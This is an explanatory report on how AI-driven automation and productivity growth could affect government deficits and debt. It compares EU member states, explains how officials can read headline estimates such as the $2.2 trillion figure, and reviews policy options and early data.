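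Governments lose part of the saving because pensioners pay less tax. The European Commission reports that people without jobs, including pensioners, pay 11.6% of labour taxes, or about 2.4% of GDP. These taxes equal roughly 15% of government spending on cash benefits. Reducing the saving by 15% would leave 1.7 points with price indexation and 1.3 points with wage indexation, still more than enough to offset the increase.

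Linking benefits to wages is easier to defend than freezing services, because pensioners then keep pace with workers. Danmarks Nationalbank (2000), the Danish central bank, warned that higher productivity does not necessarily give the government more room in its budget, because benefits and public pay in Denmark follow private wages. This warning applies when wages grow as fast as output. In the EU benchmark, wages grow by 2.8% and output by 12%, so the same rule leaves the government with a large saving.

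The saving is less secure under other assumptions. If the capital stock is fixed, the economy hardly grows, and linking benefits to prices saves nothing. Linking them to wages would save money, but only by cutting benefits by 9%. If foreigners own the added capital and governments cannot tax it, price indexation offsets about 2.2 points of the 2.9-point increase, and the deficit still rises.

### Differences between member states

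Bastani and colleagues model the same automation in each EU country, using that country's own tax rates and industries. In all 27 countries, the deficit rises if public services grow with demand and falls if they are frozen, but the size of the change varies widely.

| Country | Gap between labour and capital tax rates (points) | Change in deficit if services grow with demand (% of value added) | Change in deficit if services are frozen (% of value added) |
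|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 29.1 | +1.43 | −0.98 |
| Greece | 27.7 | +1.38 | −1.77 |
| Estonia | 26.5 | +1.29 | −0.78 |
| Italy | 24.3 | +1.20 | −1.28 |
| Sweden | 22.6 | +1.10 | −1.65 |
| Germany | 17.5 | +0.86 | −1.30 |
| France | 11.6 | +0.59 | −1.93 |
| Netherlands | 7.1 | +0.42 | −2.53 |
| Luxembourg | 7.3 | +0.41 | −2.02 |

When services follow demand, most of the variation comes from the tax gap, and much less comes from the size of the public sector. Multiplying each gap by 4.5, the approximate fall in the labour share, and adding 0.1 for spending gives close to the published figures.

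Some positions in the ranking depend on how statisticians classify income. The national accounts do not separate a self-employed person's pay from the return on their equipment, and Bastani and colleagues count all of it as capital income. In Greece, this income amounts to 22% of GDP, and governments collect little tax on it. If two thirds of it counted as labour income, Greece would drop from second place to twenty-third, while the EU-wide increase would hardly change, at 0.83%. Sweden records most of its employer charges as payroll taxes rather than as employees' pay, and reclassifying them as pay lowers its increase from 1.10% to 0.91%.

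Governments also change their tax rates. The European Commission reports that between 2014 and 2024 the average tax rate on labour rose by 8.8 points in Cyprus and fell by 5.4 points in Hungary. It also reports that governments looking for more revenue tend to raise it from labour. With automation at the benchmark scale, a rise like Cyprus's would add about 0.4 points to the deficit increase if the capital rate stayed the same. A government that closes today's deficit by taxing wages more heavily loses more revenue, relative to the size of its economy, when machines take over work.

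### Time, interest and unemployment

The model compares the economy before and after automation but does not cover the years between. Labour shares have historically fallen by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace the benchmark amount of automation could take 25 to 50 years. If it took ten years, the deficit would rise by nearly 0.1% of value added each year.

Leaving out interest on public debt also hides a benefit of growth. A debt of 100% of value added would fall to 89% if the economy grew by 12.6%. If interest and growth rates were equal, a deficit 0.87 points higher every year would cancel that 11-point reduction in about 13 years, or sooner if automation pushed up interest rates.

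This partly explains why an OECD estimate looks more favourable. The Financial Express' *What AI windfall?* (2026) reports that an AI productivity surge, if it raised employment, would reduce debt across OECD countries in 2036 from the 150% of output that the organisation expects to 140%. Output about 7% higher with the same debt would produce that reduction, even if the annual budget did not improve.

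Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that lower employment, which their model rules out, would probably make the fiscal pressure worse than they estimate. In their model, 1% fewer workers would reduce output, tax receipts and demand for services by about 1% each, so the direct cost relative to output would come from benefits. If each displaced worker received benefits worth half the average wage, each 1% of workers without a job would cost about 0.24% of value added. Unemployment of a little under 4% would therefore double the benchmark increase in the deficit.

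## Using an estimate in a budget or policy decision

Officials and legislators usually see these estimates in headlines. In July 2026, Fortune ran an article by Bove headlined "AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say". The $2.2 trillion figure comes from Harris and colleagues, who studied a once-in-a-generation productivity boom. Before using it, an official should check its unit and time horizon, its baseline, what it holds fixed, whether its sign changes under other assumptions, and who published it.

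### Unit and horizon

The $2.2 trillion is a reduction in one year's deficit, in 2036, whereas legislators are used to ten-year totals, such as the $4.7 trillion cost of the 2025 tax law. A saving that built up steadily to $2.2 trillion a year would total about $12 trillion over ten years, more than twice the cost of the law. Comparing the $2.2 trillion directly with the $4.7 trillion would wrongly suggest that AI could pay for less than half of the law.

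Dollar amounts for 2036 also look large because the economy will have grown and prices will have risen. CBO's projections imply a GDP of about $46 trillion that year, so the saving is a little under 5% of GDP. The same share of today's GDP would be about $1.5 trillion.

The official should also convert the growth behind the saving to an annual rate. It comes to about two extra percentage points a year, at least four times the gain in the shared-gains scenario of Dynan and colleagues.

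### Baseline

Harris and colleagues start from CBO's projection, which already includes 0.1 percentage points a year of productivity growth from AI. Counting that growth twice makes little difference when the scenario adds two points.

Whether a budget baseline already includes AI matters a great deal for small estimates. Gaudette and Moller estimated that AI would reduce federal debt by $435 billion using CBO rules published in March 2025, before CBO added AI to its baseline. Subtracting the $435 billion from the debt in CBO's 2026 projection would count more than half of the gain twice, because CBO's allowance for AI makes output 1% larger by 2036 and Arnon's path makes it 1.5% larger by 2035.

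### What the figure holds fixed

The word "fake" in the headline is misleading. The $2.2 trillion is what an ordinary productivity boom would save, and the five offsets that Harris and colleagues identify are some of the factors held constant in that estimate.

The five offsets don't include how Congress responds. They leave a saving of about 1.6 to 2.4% of GDP, but even that requires Congress to let spending shrink relative to the economy. If non-interest spending kept pace with GDP, even an economy 25% larger would cut the deficit by only 0.9 percentage points.

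### Whether the sign survives

Officials rarely have time to vary every assumption, but two or three usually matter most. For a deficit estimate, these are the size of the growth effect and how spending and interest rates respond. In the rough calculation from CBO's figures for an economy 25% larger, changing the assumptions about spending and interest rates turns a 4.9-point cut in the deficit into a 1.3-point increase.

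In the model used in a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion article, *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?*, raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.7% a year increases the 2035 deficit from 7.2% of GDP to 7.9%. Higher incomes make health care more expensive and increase demand for it, so health spending reaches 21.7% of GDP instead of 21%. The government pays about half of the increase, which adds about 0.35 percentage points to the deficit. The real interest rate is also half a point higher, which eventually adds about another half a point to the deficit if the debt is as large as GDP.

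This result assumes that health care remains slow to adopt AI, but one of Harris and colleagues' simulations concentrates the boom in health care. A legislator who counts on a saving is therefore also making an assumption about future health spending.

The direction of an estimated effect can be reliable for one quantity and not for another. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP rises under every assumption they test about capital supply, but the change in the average wage ranges from −9% to +30%. Someone planning wage policy would need to treat that scenario far more cautiously than someone forecasting output.

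### Who published it

The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which funded the study by Harris and colleagues, campaigns for lower federal debt and so has reason to welcome the study's conclusion that AI won't fix the deficit. Anthropic, which published the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, sells AI and benefits when people expect it to be powerful. A government benefits from forecasting fast growth because it can then promise smaller deficits without raising taxes or cutting spending.

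An official can use these interests to decide which assumptions to examine first, but they don't show that an estimate is wrong. Anthropic also published the finding that nearly 18% of cognitive workers would be unemployed in its extreme scenario, which is not good publicity for the company.

### How governments have used growth estimates

The US administration assumes real GDP will grow by 3% a year, while others assume 2%. According to the Washington Examiner, AI appears to be a significant part of the reason. This growth, together with higher tariffs and lower interest rates, allows the administration to project that the deficit will halve over ten years instead of doubling.

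Extra growth alone could not close the deficits that CBO projects. Reason's figures imply that one more percentage point of productivity growth would raise about $4 trillion over a decade, a sixth of those deficits. The administration also assumes lower interest rates alongside faster growth, whereas in CBO's calculations rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a G20 meeting that the only way out of debt is to grow out of it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?*. CBO's director disagrees. Ma (2026) reports in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* that steadying the debt through growth alone would take growth of 5 to 6%, compared with Bessent's 3%. The economist Justin Wolfers also doubts Bessent's claim, and writes in *AI Won't Fix Our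 Debt* (2026) that even optimists do not forecast the growth that the government needs.

The government now pays about 3.2% interest on a debt of 101% of GDP and runs a primary deficit of 2.6% of GDP. By the debt formula, the ratio stays constant if GDP grows by 3.2 + 2.6, or 5.8% a year. That rate includes inflation, so if prices rise by 2% a year, real growth would have to be a little under 4%. Comparing 5 to 6% with 3% is therefore valid only if both figures treat inflation the same way. The calculation also assumes constant interest rates. If they rose as much as growth, faster growth would eventually stabilise the ratio only by shrinking the primary deficit.

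A fiscal plan from the think tank Third Way counts on AI to cut the deficit by 0.8% of GDP, which is 15% of the reduction needed to reach its target of a 3% deficit. The estimate comes from the Yale Budget Lab, which took its productivity growth assumption from a survey. Without that growth, Congress would have to find more than $350 billion a year elsewhere by 2035.

Klement (2026), in *From AI productivity to lower debt?*, points to the history in Bales's study of AI and US debt, published by the German state development bank KfW. The steam engine, electricity and the computer each went through years or decades of excitement with little productivity growth. If AI follows the same pattern, a ten-year budget could count gains that arrive only after the decade ends, while the tax deductions for chips reduce revenue immediately.

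### Scenarios and probabilities

Scenarios are enough when an official wants to find out what could go wrong, or when the same choice is best in every scenario. The official also needs a probability for each scenario when a choice pays off in some and loses money in others, or when a budget has to contain a single number.

Suppose a standby retraining system costs $2 billion a year and would save $20 billion a year if AI displaced workers on a large scale. The system is worth having if the chance of large-scale displacement is above 10%. An official can take the $20 billion estimate from a scenario, but still has to judge whether the chance is above 10%.

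News reports sometimes treat a scenario as a forecast. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, a figure he said sounded "very outlandish". The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) calls this a forecast that output will nearly double from $30 trillion, although the increase is 47%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) also gives a modest scenario of $34.1 trillion. Both scenarios imply a GDP of about $33.5 trillion without AI, so AI adds about $11 trillion in the extreme scenario and half a trillion in the modest one.

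Surveys are the main source of probabilities. For example, the 2.5% productivity growth in the Yale debt scenarios is economists' median forecast for 2025 to 2030 in the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which published that survey, also found that about 80% of each group it polled expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026.

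That 80% is a share of people, not a probability. Every one of them could also believe there is a 30% chance of dramatic change. A median doesn't reflect such risks. If AI has an 80% chance of adding 0.1 points to annual growth and a 20% chance of adding 2 points, the median is 0.1 but the average is 0.48.

Medians for separate questions may also be inconsistent with each other. The experts in the survey expect many people to leave the workforce, so most of them do not expect their productivity forecast to coincide with full employment. Yet only that combination stabilises debt in the Yale scenarios. The scenarios also needed growth rates up to 2035, five years beyond the period that the 2.5% covers. The survey dates from March 2026, and opinions about AI change quickly, as Acemoglu's did on agents.

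### Choices that hold up across scenarios

Dynan and colleagues consider it "exceedingly difficult" to attach probabilities to their scenarios, so they look for policies that would be useful in several of them. Waiting would let Congress design its response to fit whatever problem appeared, but it takes time to collect data and for legislators to agree. When imports from China displaced American factory workers, much of the policy debate came after the damage had become entrenched. If AI's gains go mostly to owners of capital, waiting could also give those owners the political power to block a response.

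*How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, suggests starting with limited versions of worker training and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. It also suggests that the government begin buying modest amounts of company shares, so that the public receives some of the income from capital. In a crisis, Congress could expand these programmes faster than it could create them.

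The training and insurance would be useful even if AI had little effect, since trade and ordinary technical change will continue to displace workers. Buying shares is riskier because the government would probably borrow to pay for them, and prices may already include the profits investors expect from AI. Dynan and colleagues did not estimate the cost of starting early, but think it might be small.

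A universal basic income works less well across the range of scenarios. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Even a payment of $3,000 would use up all the new revenue in Reason's growth scenario. Spending that much would be an expensive mistake if most people kept their jobs.

Congress could also write automatic triggers into law, so that help for displaced workers begins when unemployment stays above a set level, or share purchases begin when capital's share of income passes a threshold. CRFB's proposal to link tax brackets to actual growth works similarly. Triggers avoid the delay of passing a law, but choosing the statistic is difficult. In the scenario where capital takes all the gains, the unemployment rate rises by 2 points while labour force participation falls by 4. An unemployment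 trigger would miss many of the people who stop looking for work, because they do not count as unemployed. A trigger based on capital's share of GDP could go off only because firms had bought more short-lived chips.

Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

### What the data show so far

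Soto and colleagues list public data that could show whether AI's effects are spreading beyond investment. The table matches some of these series, and the labour share, to the points on which the models differ.

| Data | Dispute it bears on | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey of firms' AI use, every two weeks | How quickly firms adopt AI | Rising, but most use is shallow |
| Productivity growth in the industries most and least exposed to AI | How much AI saves on each task | Faster in exposed industries, but no clear change in trend |
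| Layoffs and job openings in information industries | Whether AI replaces workers or helps them | Slower hiring of young workers more than layoffs |
| Unemployment and participation, by age | Whether displaced workers find jobs | Overall unemployment moderate |
| Labour share, before and after depreciation | How much tax revenue governments lose | Record low before depreciation, mostly for older reasons |

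Comparing industries should reveal an effect sooner than national productivity would. The OECD's estimates of productivity gains over ten years, 15 to 20% in knowledge-intensive services and 1 to 2% in manual industries, imply a gap of roughly 1.3 to 1.7 points a year. In the same study, AI adds only 0.25 to 0.6 points to annual national TFP growth, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The comparison works only if analysts account for productivity already growing faster in the exposed industries before AI.

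Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find that AI has had small and mixed effects on jobs, mainly among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They also find only a small effect on national productivity, and they attribute most of the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI.

CSIS calculates that slower growth in labour accounts for the whole pickup in measured productivity. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity, which removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder, rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. An official who credited AI with the recent pickup could budget for growth that soon fades.

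Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US firms and found that executives see gains from AI and expect larger ones, but that measured gains are smaller than the executives perceive. The gains come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from cutting costs. If that pattern continues, Acemoglu's formula will miss part of AI's effect because it counts only savings on existing tasks.

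Weak data so far do not rule out large effects later. National figures will not soon distinguish Acemoglu's estimate from Arnon's, because both imply less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year until at least 2027. The extreme scenario is much easier to test. It assumes that AI is involved in about 7% of workers' tasks by the start of 2028, five times the share in mid-2026, so surveys of how intensively people use AI could show within about a year whether the economy is on that path.
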